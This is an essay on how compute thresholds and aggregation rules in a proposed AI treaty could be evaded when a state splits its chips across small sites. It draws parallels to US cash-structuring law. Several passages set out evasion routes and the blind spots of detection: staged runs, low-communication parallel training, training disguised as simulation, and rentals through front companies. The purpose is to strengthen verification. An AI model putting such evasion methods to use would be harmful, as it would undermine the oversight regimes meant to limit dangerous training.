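# Anti-structuring and aggregation rules when the evader is a state

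## Thresholds, splitting and aggregation rules

Structuring means splitting an activity into parts that each stay below a legal threshold, in order to escape the duty attached to that threshold. The best-known case is in banking, where people break up a large sum of cash so that no single deposit triggers a report. Computer chips that have to be declared can be split up in the same way. Suppose a treaty requires its members to declare every set of AI chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, and an inspector finds a room with 15. The room may belong to a university group that could only afford 15 and wasn't thinking about the treaty. It may also be one of many such rooms that a government has filled for a single covert project. The chip count, racks and electricity bill would be the same in both cases, so the inspector couldn't use them to tell which kind of room she had found.

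A threshold is a quantity above which somebody has to report an activity, submit it to monitoring or stop it. In the example, the unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which allows different makes of chip to be measured on a single scale. An aggregation rule determines which separate parts an official adds together before comparing the total with the threshold.

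Let q be the number of H100-equivalents at a site and T the threshold. Without an aggregation rule, a duty arises only at a site where q > T. With one, the official first sorts the sites into groups and then compares the sum of q over each group with T. If T is between 15 and 30, two rooms with 15 H100-equivalents each trigger no duty separately, but they do when grouped. The hard part is defining the group. A rule could group the chips in one building, but then an owner with two buildings can avoid the duty by splitting chips between them. It could group everything one owner controls, but then somebody has to identify the owner. It could also group everything inside a country's borders. Splitting chips between sites in that country would then not avoid the duty on paper, but the inspector would have to find every room that holds them to calculate the sum.

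### Staying small, splitting and hiding

The drafters of the threshold left room for a laboratory that has 12 chips because its work needs 12, so that laboratory is not structuring. A hall of 10,000 undeclared chips behind a false shopfront is concealment of a large site rather than structuring. It needs no aggregation rule, because once an inspector gets inside, the count alone proves the breach.

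Structuring is odder than either because each part is lawful on its own, and the owner might leave every room open to inspection. The whole is objectionable because of a link between the rooms, such as a common owner or a common job, together with the reason for dividing them. Neither is a property of any single room. In practice an evader would probably hide the links, and perhaps some of the rooms too, so the categories overlap. They still call for different evidence, since a count is enough to settle the case of a hidden hall, but a split project also requires evidence that the rooms are connected.

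A chain of clinics with 15 chips in each of twenty branches would be an awkward in-between case, because it spread the chips to match its branches and not to escape a rule. A rule that groups chips by owner would still catch the chain, since it applies to the total regardless of motive. This burdens the clinics, but it is also the main attraction of aggregation rules for a treaty, because an inspector who can show the total does not have to show intent.

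### Why the threshold counts computing

Governments that worry about dangerous AI would presumably rather limit what a system can do than how much computation went into it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this and uses computation as the available proxy. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters until it performs well, which takes an enormous number of elementary calculations. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is its training compute, which developers can estimate before they start.

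Computing also leaves a physical trail, unlike algorithms, and this matters at least as much to an inspector. Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, claim only that the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year on the historical trend that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite. A 16-chip threshold that tracked this trend would fall below two chips after two years. This is one reason the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues restricts research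 into better algorithms as well as chips. A falling threshold makes split holdings harder to find, because more sites matter and each is smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the tasks that face an AI treaty's inspectors and concluded that the search for hidden capacity is the one that becomes intractable as the threshold falls.

A treaty can set its threshold on the total computation used in training (FLOP) or on the speed of the hardware in a cluster (FLOP per second). Verifying the first requires knowing what the chips were doing over weeks or months, while an inspector can check the second by counting the equipment in a single visit.

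One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at a standard precision, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16. They would take a little over seven days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues get the same figures by assuming a coarser number format, which doubles the speed, and chips running at half their capacity, which halves it. A cap on computing speed is therefore in effect also a cap on total operations, because few people would wait two years for a model that will be out of date when it arrives.

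But the two-year figure assumes that one room works alone. If rooms pool their work, a limit on each room does not limit their total. Splitting a forbidden training run across rooms removes the duty to declare them, and with it the inspector's routine access. The run is still unlawful, because its total FLOP is the same wherever the chips are.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an international agreement, with a full treaty text and commentary on each article. It would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task, which MIRI regards as a likely cause of human extinction. The halt could last decades, and existing AI would remain in use.

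The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two would form the first Executive Council, where proactive decisions need consensus and each member can veto the technical body that runs the inspections. States that stay outside would find it hard to buy AI chips at all, because the draft presumes denial of any sale to them. Within the coalition, the main quantitative lines are these:

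| What the draft counts | Line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Further training of an existing model | above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Training run below the prohibited levels | above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, possible monitoring |
| Set of AI chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration, location in a monitored facility |

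The upper limit is strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft's commentary places near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit below that level to leave a margin for better algorithms.

The 16-chip threshold is a compromise between several pressures. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists will not cross the threshold by accident. They can reach the 10^22 level in a week, but would need an impractically long time to reach the prohibited level. A lower threshold would be safer in principle but harder to enforce. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear how easy it is to find sites with 1,000 chips, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The draft allows the threshold to be lowered later, for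 instance to 8 chips. Its drafters describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

Holders may leave chips below the threshold where they are without declaring them, provided they do not combine them into something larger or move them to defeat monitoring. The draft therefore has an aggregation rule, which counts chips together if they share a location or a sufficiently close network connection, and it separately requires states not to disperse their holdings.

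The importance of those clauses became clearer in April 2026. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises modelling which found that large training runs could feasibly be split across sub-threshold sites, and MIRI tightened its definition of a declarable cluster in response. The original wording already outlawed such an operation but was hard to enforce, because the operator of a small site, such as the room with 15 chips, could deny that it was part of a larger operation. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret under the tightened rule, given whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and the initial round-up of existing chips, but no state has yet tried such a regime.

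### What states have agreed by late 2026

As of late November 2026, no treaty in force limits AI training, and no publicly known agreement requires one state to declare its AI chips to another. Ordinary regulation does use computing thresholds. Scher and Thiergart cite the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a US executive order of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. Those rules required companies to report to a government.

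During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two states that matter most to the MIRI draft, agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly parallel except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development.

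Even the incident channel between the US and China is unfinished. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in the same article that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

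The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. A limit on computing looks even further off. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in a speech that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). In the same week, his administration tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

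The MIRI draft acknowledges that it is designed for political conditions that do not yet exist. It suggests building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The problem of the 15-chip room does not depend on the draft's particular numbers, however. Any treaty with a threshold leaves some things below it, and somebody has to decide whether they should be counted together.

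### Who does the adding

Under an ordinary regulation, companies hold the chips, and a public authority adds them up using sales records and its power to question employees. The MIRI draft relies on much the same methods to find the smaller sites. Each government would require its residents to report their clusters. It would also trace purchases through distributors, interview the technicians who build data centres and send in the police where it suspected concealment, while international inspectors observed. This may work fairly well against a private company that has spread its chips over forty rooms, because the government wants to find them.

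A government with a covert project of its own has no such wish. It may own the rooms, or command the people who do, and its own ministries hold the records that would connect one room to the next. Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat to an AI agreement, so they doubt that inspectors could safely ignore small data centres. Scher and colleagues likewise acknowledge that gathering chips into declared sites may give too little assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. They look to foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections to fill the gap. Those could lead an inspector to the room with 15 chips, but she would still have to show what it belongs to, and the state that could tell her is the one under suspicion. It is therefore unclear what an aggregation rule can do when the state it applies to is the one splitting up the chips.

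## How a structuring offence catches a firm

When a bank customer splits up a sum of cash, someone else adds up the parts. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to report large cash transactions to the Treasury, because criminals were increasingly using banks to move their money. *§ 1010.310 Reports of transactions in currency*, a regulation of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), requires a report on any deposit, withdrawal or exchange of cash above $10,000. The bank must also check the identity of the person at the counter and record whose money it is.

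Congress allowed the Treasury to demand a report from anyone involved in the transaction, but the Treasury put the duty on the bank alone. The customer, who may have a reason to hide the payment, therefore doesn't have to report it. A bank that wilfully fails to file commits a crime of its own.

The $10,000 reporting threshold still stood in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, though the Treasury was considering an increase. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise it to $30,000. FinCEN has lowered it to $1,000 for currency exchangers, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* notes that FinCEN also encourages those businesses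 to report payments that appear to be split to stay under $1,000.

### Three deposits of $4,000

Under the federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as a single bank, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day.

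Suppose a café owner deposits $12,000 in cash on Monday, paying $4,000 into her account at each of three branches of her bank. No single deposit reaches the threshold, but the total does, so the bank has to file a report once it knows that all three are hers. It doesn't need to know why she used three branches, and she may just have been running errands across town.

Now suppose she deposits $4,000 on Monday, $4,000 on Tuesday and $4,000 on Wednesday. The bank starts a new total each day, so it never has to file a report, and its records don't show whether she split up a larger sum. If the café takes in $4,000 a day, she has done nothing wrong. But if she had the whole $12,000 on Monday and held most of it back to prevent a report, she has committed a federal crime, even though each deposit would have been lawful by itself and the bank was right not to file.

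She could get the same result in a single day by using three banks, since each bank adds up only its own transactions. The aggregation rule therefore misses transactions split across days or banks, and the structuring offence covers them. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules, to help somebody else do so, or to try. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was breaking another US law at the same time or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

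Because an attempt is enough, even Monday's three deposits could be criminal if the café owner chose three branches in the hope that nobody would add them up. This is true even though the bank reported them. A model instruction in the U.S. Department of Justice's *2183. Jury Instruction*, now out of date on another point, allowed jurors to convict whether or not the bank had filed a report.

Regulators could close some of these gaps by adding up transactions over a longer period, as they do for ordinary businesses. A car dealer who takes cash for one sale, or for several related sales, has to add up the payments over twelve months, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Three payments of $4,000 on three days for the same car would lead to a report, whatever the buyer's motive. This works because the dealer knows which payments belong to which car. A café's deposits can't be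 grouped that way, and a bank that added up such deposits over a year would report nearly every shop that takes cash.

### How much the evader has to know

Congress created the offence in 1986 to deal with drug money. Until then, some appeals courts had held that structuring wasn't a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. The new offence depended on the customer's state of mind, and in 1994 the Supreme Court had to decide what the customer must know or intend to be guilty.

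*Ratzlaf v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1994, arose from a debt of $160,000 that Waldemar Ratzlaf, a restaurant owner from Portland, Oregon, ran up playing blackjack at a Reno casino in October 1988. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full amount without a report. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so he bought several cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

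Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in his dissent that the cheques were for $9,500 each. At some banks Ratzlaf and his wife tried to buy two, but cancelled when they learned that the bank would have to file a report. Aggregation worked within a single bank, so the Ratzlafs avoided it by driving from one bank to another.

The trial court sentenced Ratzlaf to 15 months in prison and fined him $26,300, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Prosecutors never claimed that he had got the cash unlawfully. He admitted that he had split the payments to avoid the reports, but argued that he hadn't known this was illegal.

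The Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that the penalties for structuring applied only to someone who knew it was unlawful. At the time, those penalties were in a separate section, which covered anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. Since the offence already required a purpose of evading reports, the majority reasoned that "willfully" had to require something more.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, also doubted that structuring is obviously wicked. A business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and another depositor might fear that a report would attract burglars. Ginsburg cited an 1873 decision about a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court saw no fraud in paying with two $10 cheques instead.

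Blackmun thought that somebody who splits up tens of thousands of dollars to stop a bank from reporting the transaction already knows that the government regulates cash, and can hardly complain of a lack of warning. He predicted that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority replied that juries could infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct.

Blackmun was closer to the truth in the short run. The U.S. Department of Justice recalls that investigators had generally not collected evidence on whether suspects knew the law, that many pending prosecutions collapsed, and that people with old convictions flooded the courts with petitions. Congress changed the statute within nine months. From 23 September 1994 the structuring offence had its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors still have to show that the customer knew about the bank's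 duty to report and meant to evade it, but they no longer have to show that he knew structuring was a crime.

### Lawful money

Purpose is hard to observe, and investigators are tempted to infer it from the pattern of deposits. In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who audits the US tax service, examined how the service had used the structuring law to seize money. The seizures relied on civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property connected with an offence without convicting anyone. The government has to show only that a violation is more likely than not.

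TIGTA's auditors drew a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. They excluded five that didn't belong in the sample and 23 in which they couldn't tell where the money had come from, which left 278. In 252 of these, or 91 per cent, the auditors found no evidence that the money came from crime or was used in any crime other than the alleged structuring. The tax service established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

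Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators generally seized the money first, based on the deposit pattern, and interviewed the owner afterwards. In 54 investigations the owner offered a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners pursued the case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

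Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes a reply from Richard Weber, then head of the tax service's criminal investigators, who pointed out that the offence applies to lawful and unlawful money alike. Some owners may well have kept their deposits small to avoid reports. But the government hardly ever had to prove that purpose to a judge, and usually relied on the pattern of deposits instead. In October 2014 the tax service stopped seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances, and it later wrote to past owners to say they could ask for their money back.

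An inspector who finds forty rooms with 15 chips each would face much the same temptation.

### The five working parts

Five parts of the cash system do the work, and each has a counterpart when a private company splits up its computing.

| Working part | Cash | A private company's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $10,000 | A number of training operations, or a quantity of chips |
| Reporter separate from the evader | The bank | A cloud company that rents out the chips |
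| Aggregation rule | One person's transactions at one bank on one business day | One customer's jobs, or all the training that went into one model |
| Proof of purpose | Evidence that the customer meant to avoid a report | Evidence that the company split the work to avoid the duty |
| Prosecutor and court that the evader does not control | Federal prosecutors and judges | The same |

These parts depend on one another. Prosecutors could do little about a split deposit without the bank's records, and the aggregation rule works only as well as the bank knows its customers. The requirement to prove purpose is meant to protect the café owner whose takings happen to be $4,000 a day, but it protects her only if somebody outside the investigation examines the evidence, which almost never happened in the seizure cases.

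### Adding up a training run

The three deposits have a close counterpart in AI. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a company wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26. It could train in three stages of 4 × 10^25, saving the partly trained model after each stage and loading it for the next. Every stage is below the threshold, and the finished model is the same as if the company had never stopped.

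On paper, existing AI laws already address structuring by adding up the computing used to develop a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes developers of the largest models publish safety information, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. This total is also cumulative and includes the computing used to generate artificial training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take the same approach.

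Both laws add up computing by model, so the total doesn't reset each day as it does at a bank, and the developer's reason for pausing between stages doesn't matter. But the developer calculates the total itself. If it left out a stage, a regulator would need another source of information to notice, and neither law requires a third party to report the computing as a bank reports cash transactions.

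In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) would give that role to cloud companies. They consider three ways for a customer to escape notice. The customer can run the stages of training one after another, perhaps with different providers, which is the easiest method because the technical work hardly changes. It can train copies of the model that exchange updates side by side under several accounts. Or it can disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

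Seferis and Fist's method starts with single jobs. The cloud company measures a job's total operations, its speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between the machines that run it, and compares these with three limits, C, R and B respectively. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, one that reaches only one or two counts as potential training, and the company discards the rest. C has to be far below the legal threshold because the job may be only part of something larger. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24.

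Under the aggregation rule, somebody next adds up each customer's flagged jobs that follow one another, and those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. If the sum reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches R, the customer is due for an inspection. In the three-stage example, each stage's operation count is forty times C, so the cloud company would flag all three, and their total exceeds 10^26.

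The speed limit, R, is meant to stop a customer from cutting the run into hundreds of stages, each below C. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, and they regard a delay of three years or more as nearly as good as prevention, because the rest of the field will have moved on. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years requires an average speed of about 10^18 operations per second, which is roughly what a thousand H100s deliver at full speed. If R is set there, faster jobs reach the limit however finely the customer divides the run, and slower jobs take too long. Adding fake activity to a training job doesn't disguise it, because the customer can't remove the operations, speed and bandwidth that the training needs.

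Five assumptions carry the argument:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs.
- Those companies can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They check identities, and so know which customer is running which job.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator.
- Developers are not willing to wait years for a model.

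Cloud companies already do much of the recording and identity checking. Only part of the reporting exists, and Seferis and Fist consider the main obstacle political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Their analysis rests on assumptions. They did not run the method on real cloud records, and they point out that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't resemble frontier training, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would produce. They would accept a fair number, because few companies can afford such runs and the first consequence is an inspection, which is milder than seizing a company's bank account.

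The method depends heavily on identity checks because it adds up jobs customer by customer. A developer that rented chips through three apparently unrelated companies would have its jobs counted in three separate totals. The checks would have to identify the companies' real owner, much as a bank has to record on whose behalf someone is depositing cash. A developer with its own data centres is harder still to catch, because it is both the cloud company and the evader.

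Seferis and Fist concede one technical failure case, parallel training with almost no communication. Copies that can learn nearly independently exchange little traffic that could connect them. The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, cut communication by a factor of about 500, but with models of at most a billion parameters on four servers with eight H100s each. They doubt the technique will work at the frontier, but that doubt seems weaker after MIRI's 2026 modelling of split runs. Each of those servers is half the size of the smallest cluster that the MIRI draft would require anyone to declare.

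Very small parallel jobs are a further problem, because a job below all three limits is never counted in the sum. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that detection gets harder if a run can be split into many small pieces, and suggest it may then require verification built into the chips.

Even when the method works, it gives the authorities only a reason to inspect. If a private developer had divided the run, they could then obtain its contracts and internal messages, ask its engineers why they had divided it, and put the answers before a judge. If a government had divided the run, it might well employ everyone involved, from the engineers to the prosecutor.

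## Which parts fail when the government is the evader

A café owner who splits up her cash has to reckon with a bank, a prosecutor and a judge she doesn't control. The argument that a structuring offence would not deter a government that splits up its chips runs as follows:

1. A structuring offence deters an evader only if people independent of the evader can report and punish it.
2. A government with a covert computing project can command or silence everyone at home who might report or punish it.
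3. No court above the government can try it without its consent.
4. Therefore the offence does not deter the government.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The absence of a higher court is hard to dispute. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A treaty could require its members to accept in advance, but the court would still have no police. The claim about silencing everyone at home is much more doubtful, because some of the many people in a government may refuse.

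An evader who weighs only gains and losses will hold back if d × p × L is greater than G, where d is the chance that somebody detects the split, p is the chance that punishment then follows, L is the loss from the punishment and G is the gain from the project. If d is 0.3 and p is 0.5 for a private company, the penalty has to be about seven times the gain. If the evader controls the prosecutors and p is only 0.01, the penalty has to be more than 300 times the gain. Extra inspectors who tripled the chance of detection would bring this down to about 110 times, which is still unrealistic. Better detection therefore does little to make the criminal offence a deterrent, though it may help a lot if something other than a prosecution can follow.

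### What is left of the five parts

Of the five parts that catch a private evader, the threshold is weakened least when the evader is a government, because sixteen H100-equivalents are the same amount of computing power whether a ministry or a company has them.

The aggregation rule still applies when the evader is a state, since two rooms holding 15 each count as 30 whoever owns them. But someone has to add them up, and the people best placed to do so are the distributors, cloud companies, electricity suppliers and officials who know where the hardware went. A government can license these people, buy them out, or order them to keep quiet.

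This means that separate reporters mostly disappear, except for those outside the country. A foreign chip maker keeps its own sales records, which the buyer's government can't order it to destroy. Those records help with imported chips whose first buyer the manufacturer knows, but not with chips the country made itself.

Purpose is harder to prove when the evader is a state. A ministry's emails are probably state secrets, and nobody can compel its engineers to talk to a foreign inspector. It may also be unclear whose purpose counts. The minister may have wanted to evade the treaty, while the official who chose the buildings wanted cheap electricity and the contractor wanted the fee.

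The prosecutor and court fail completely if they take orders from the people who ordered the split, but may still be of some use if they don't.

When the government is the evader, the parts of these rules that define the forbidden conduct still work, but the parts meant to deter it mostly do not. Legal philosophers have long asked whether a rule that nobody can enforce binds anyone.

### Two senses of "bind"

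A criminal law binds the café owner in two ways. Breaking it is unlawful, and someone stronger than she is can punish her for it. A treaty binds a state only in the first way. A breach is unlawful and the other parties can hold the state responsible, but there is no authority above the state to punish it.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *Of Civill Lawes*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a sovereign who can make and repeal laws can get rid of any law that troubles him. Someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Hobbes did not think judges could help either. He wrote that the sovereign is the real judge in every court, and that a subordinate judge who departs from the sovereign's reasons gives an unjust sentence.

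This is a strong argument against relying on a domestic structuring offence. A government that wanted to scatter its chips could repeal the offence, exempt its own agencies or pardon the officials involved. The argument is weaker against a treaty, because it depends on the same party having the power to bind and to release. A state that has made a promise to another state can't release itself by changing its own laws. It would need the other side's agreement, or it would have to leave the treaty openly, which would alert the other side. Hobbes had little faith in international law either, but for a different reason. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) points out that he saw relations between states as a war of all against all.

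Nearly two centuries later, the English jurist John Austin turned a similar thought into a definition of law in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He defined a command as a wish backed by the power and intention to harm whoever ignores it, a duty as liability to that harm, and a sanction as the harm itself. Law in the strict sense, for him, consists of general commands that political superiors give to political inferiors. He therefore classed much of international law as "positive morality", along with the rules of honour and fashion, which only people's opinions enforce.

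Austin wrote that the smallest chance of the smallest harm is enough to create a duty, though people are more likely to obey when the harm is larger and more probable. States fail his test because they have no superior to command them.

H. L. A. Hart attacked this theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known objection, which the encyclopedia article *John Austin (legal philosopher)* lists among several, is that threats do not create obligations. A gunman can force you to hand over your wallet, but you have no duty to give it to him. If law were only orders backed by threats, a tax office would be essentially no different from the gunman. In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart also questioned whether a habit of obedience could explain how lawmaking authority passes without a break from one ruler to the next. A new king has issued no orders yet, so nobody can have a habit of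 obeying him. Hart's explanation was that people accept rules about who may make law. Such rules can limit the lawmaker as well as empower him, so on this view a state can have real legal obligations even though nobody is above it.

Goldsmith and Levinson think that Hart and his successors largely won this argument, but that the practical problem remains of why anyone would expect a government to follow a rule that nobody enforces. Hart's reply allows an inspector to say that a split project literally violates the treaty, but it doesn't give the government a reason to stop.

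### The same gap in constitutional law

Goldsmith and Levinson add that treaties are not unusual in this respect. They divide law by whom it governs, rather than into the usual categories of domestic and international. Ordinary domestic law applies to private people, and the state administers it. Public law, which in their sense includes both constitutional and international law, applies to the state itself and can't fully rely on the state's own institutions for enforcement.

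Goldsmith and Levinson dispute the assumption, common among lawyers, that domestic courts fill this gap. They describe courts as "merely subdivisions of government", with no money or troops of their own to use against the rest of it. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, had the same worry. He told Thomas Jefferson in 1788 that majorities in every American state had repeatedly violated written limits on their power, which he called "parchment barriers". Goldsmith and Levinson also mention an in-between case, in which a state's officials are subject to its ordinary criminal law. The rules may then be clear, because a legislature wrote them, but there is still no enforcer above the state. A structuring offence aimed at a ministry would be such a case.

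The comparison also weakens the simple argument at the start of this section, that a rule can have no effect without a superior enforcer. Constitutions have no superior enforcer either, yet popular American presidents leave office at the end of their second term, and populous states put up with having the same number of senators as tiny ones.

Political scientists explain some of this as long-term self-interest. A party in power may leave its opponents free to speak because it expects to be in opposition one day and wants the same treatment. A court can support this arrangement without forcing anyone to comply, by identifying breaches so that everyone else knows when to react. International relations theorists explain treaties in much the same way. Two states may both benefit from mutual restraint, but each fears that the other will cheat. A treaty helps by defining cheating and providing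 ways to detect it.

Goldsmith and Levinson caution that many constitutional rules forbid only what powerful people have little wish to do. The same is true of many treaties. Plenty of the states that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had neither the wish nor the means to build nuclear weapons, so their compliance proves little. A limit on AI computing would be a harder test, because the states it matters to most have the chips, the engineers and a reason to want an advantage. Levinson has since extended the comparison to a book on the state as a subject of law, *Law for Leviathan* (2024).

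A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, also raises a philosophical objection to the 2009 article, which is that game theory can explain why states comply but can't determine whether the rules have authority over them. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep the two senses of "bind" apart, because a covert project would be unlawful even if the government had no consequences to fear.

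The safer, narrower conclusion is that making structuring a criminal offence does not deter a government through the threat of punishment at home. Something else may still deter it, such as the reaction it expects from the other parties, but that doesn't require a criminal offence.

### The people a covert project needs

Whether a government can really silence everyone at home depends partly on how many people are involved. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from MIRI, estimated how many sites an evader would need if each stayed within 16 H100-equivalents. The simulation gave the evader about two years and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second at each site. The cheapest arrangements that it found were these:

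| Size of training run | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit | 2 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The larger estimates are less certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. The largest real run that used this family of methods took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the limit in the MIRI draft.

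Rahman argues that splitting a project makes it more vulnerable to whistleblowers. Every site needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them could talk, while a single secure building might need only a small team. The argument is persuasive for 625 sites, and more so for 4,706. But the table shows that an evader could pass the draft's limit with two rooms and match DeepSeek-V3 with seven. A government could surely find enough loyal technicians to run seven rooms.

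The figures are for a threshold that counts only computing speed. Rahman recommends that a site should also have to register if its chips hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the capacity of 16 H100s. Without this limit, many evaders would choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed, because each site could then hold a larger model. By Rahman's estimate, the extra limit would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half. A state could easily afford the increase, but it would find it harder to keep the extra staff quiet.

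In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined six ways to check compliance, including whistleblower programmes. They like these programmes because they are simple, have precedents and need no new technology, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. An engineer at a private company may report a violation because she dislikes her employer or wants a reward, whereas an engineer on a secret state project may believe that she is protecting her country and may rightly fear being imprisoned if she speaks up.

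The usual incentives for whistleblowers also fail. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of any penalty that results from their report and protects them from retaliation. A government that is itself the evader won't impose a penalty to share, and it would have to protect whistleblowers from its own retaliation. A rival government could offer money and asylum instead, but as Rahman acknowledges, one state's programme can't easily reach insiders at another state's projects.

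### Independent courts

Suppose two governments each order an engineer to divide a cluster among forty buildings. One government has independent courts, a free press and regular elections, while the other has none of these.

In the first country the engineer could refuse, challenge her dismissal and perhaps talk to a journalist. Her superiors would also have to think about the next election, because a new government could open the files and prosecute the officials who signed the orders. Goldsmith and Levinson mention that parties sometimes support an independent judiciary as insurance against the day they lose power. The prospect of losing power may also make an official hesitate to sign the purchase order for the fortieth building. So the chance of punishment, p, is low for the state but not quite zero for the people who act for it.

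In the second country, judges answer to the rulers, who expect to stay in power. An engineer who reported the project to a foreign inspector might be charged with treason in the same courts that were supposed to enforce the treaty.

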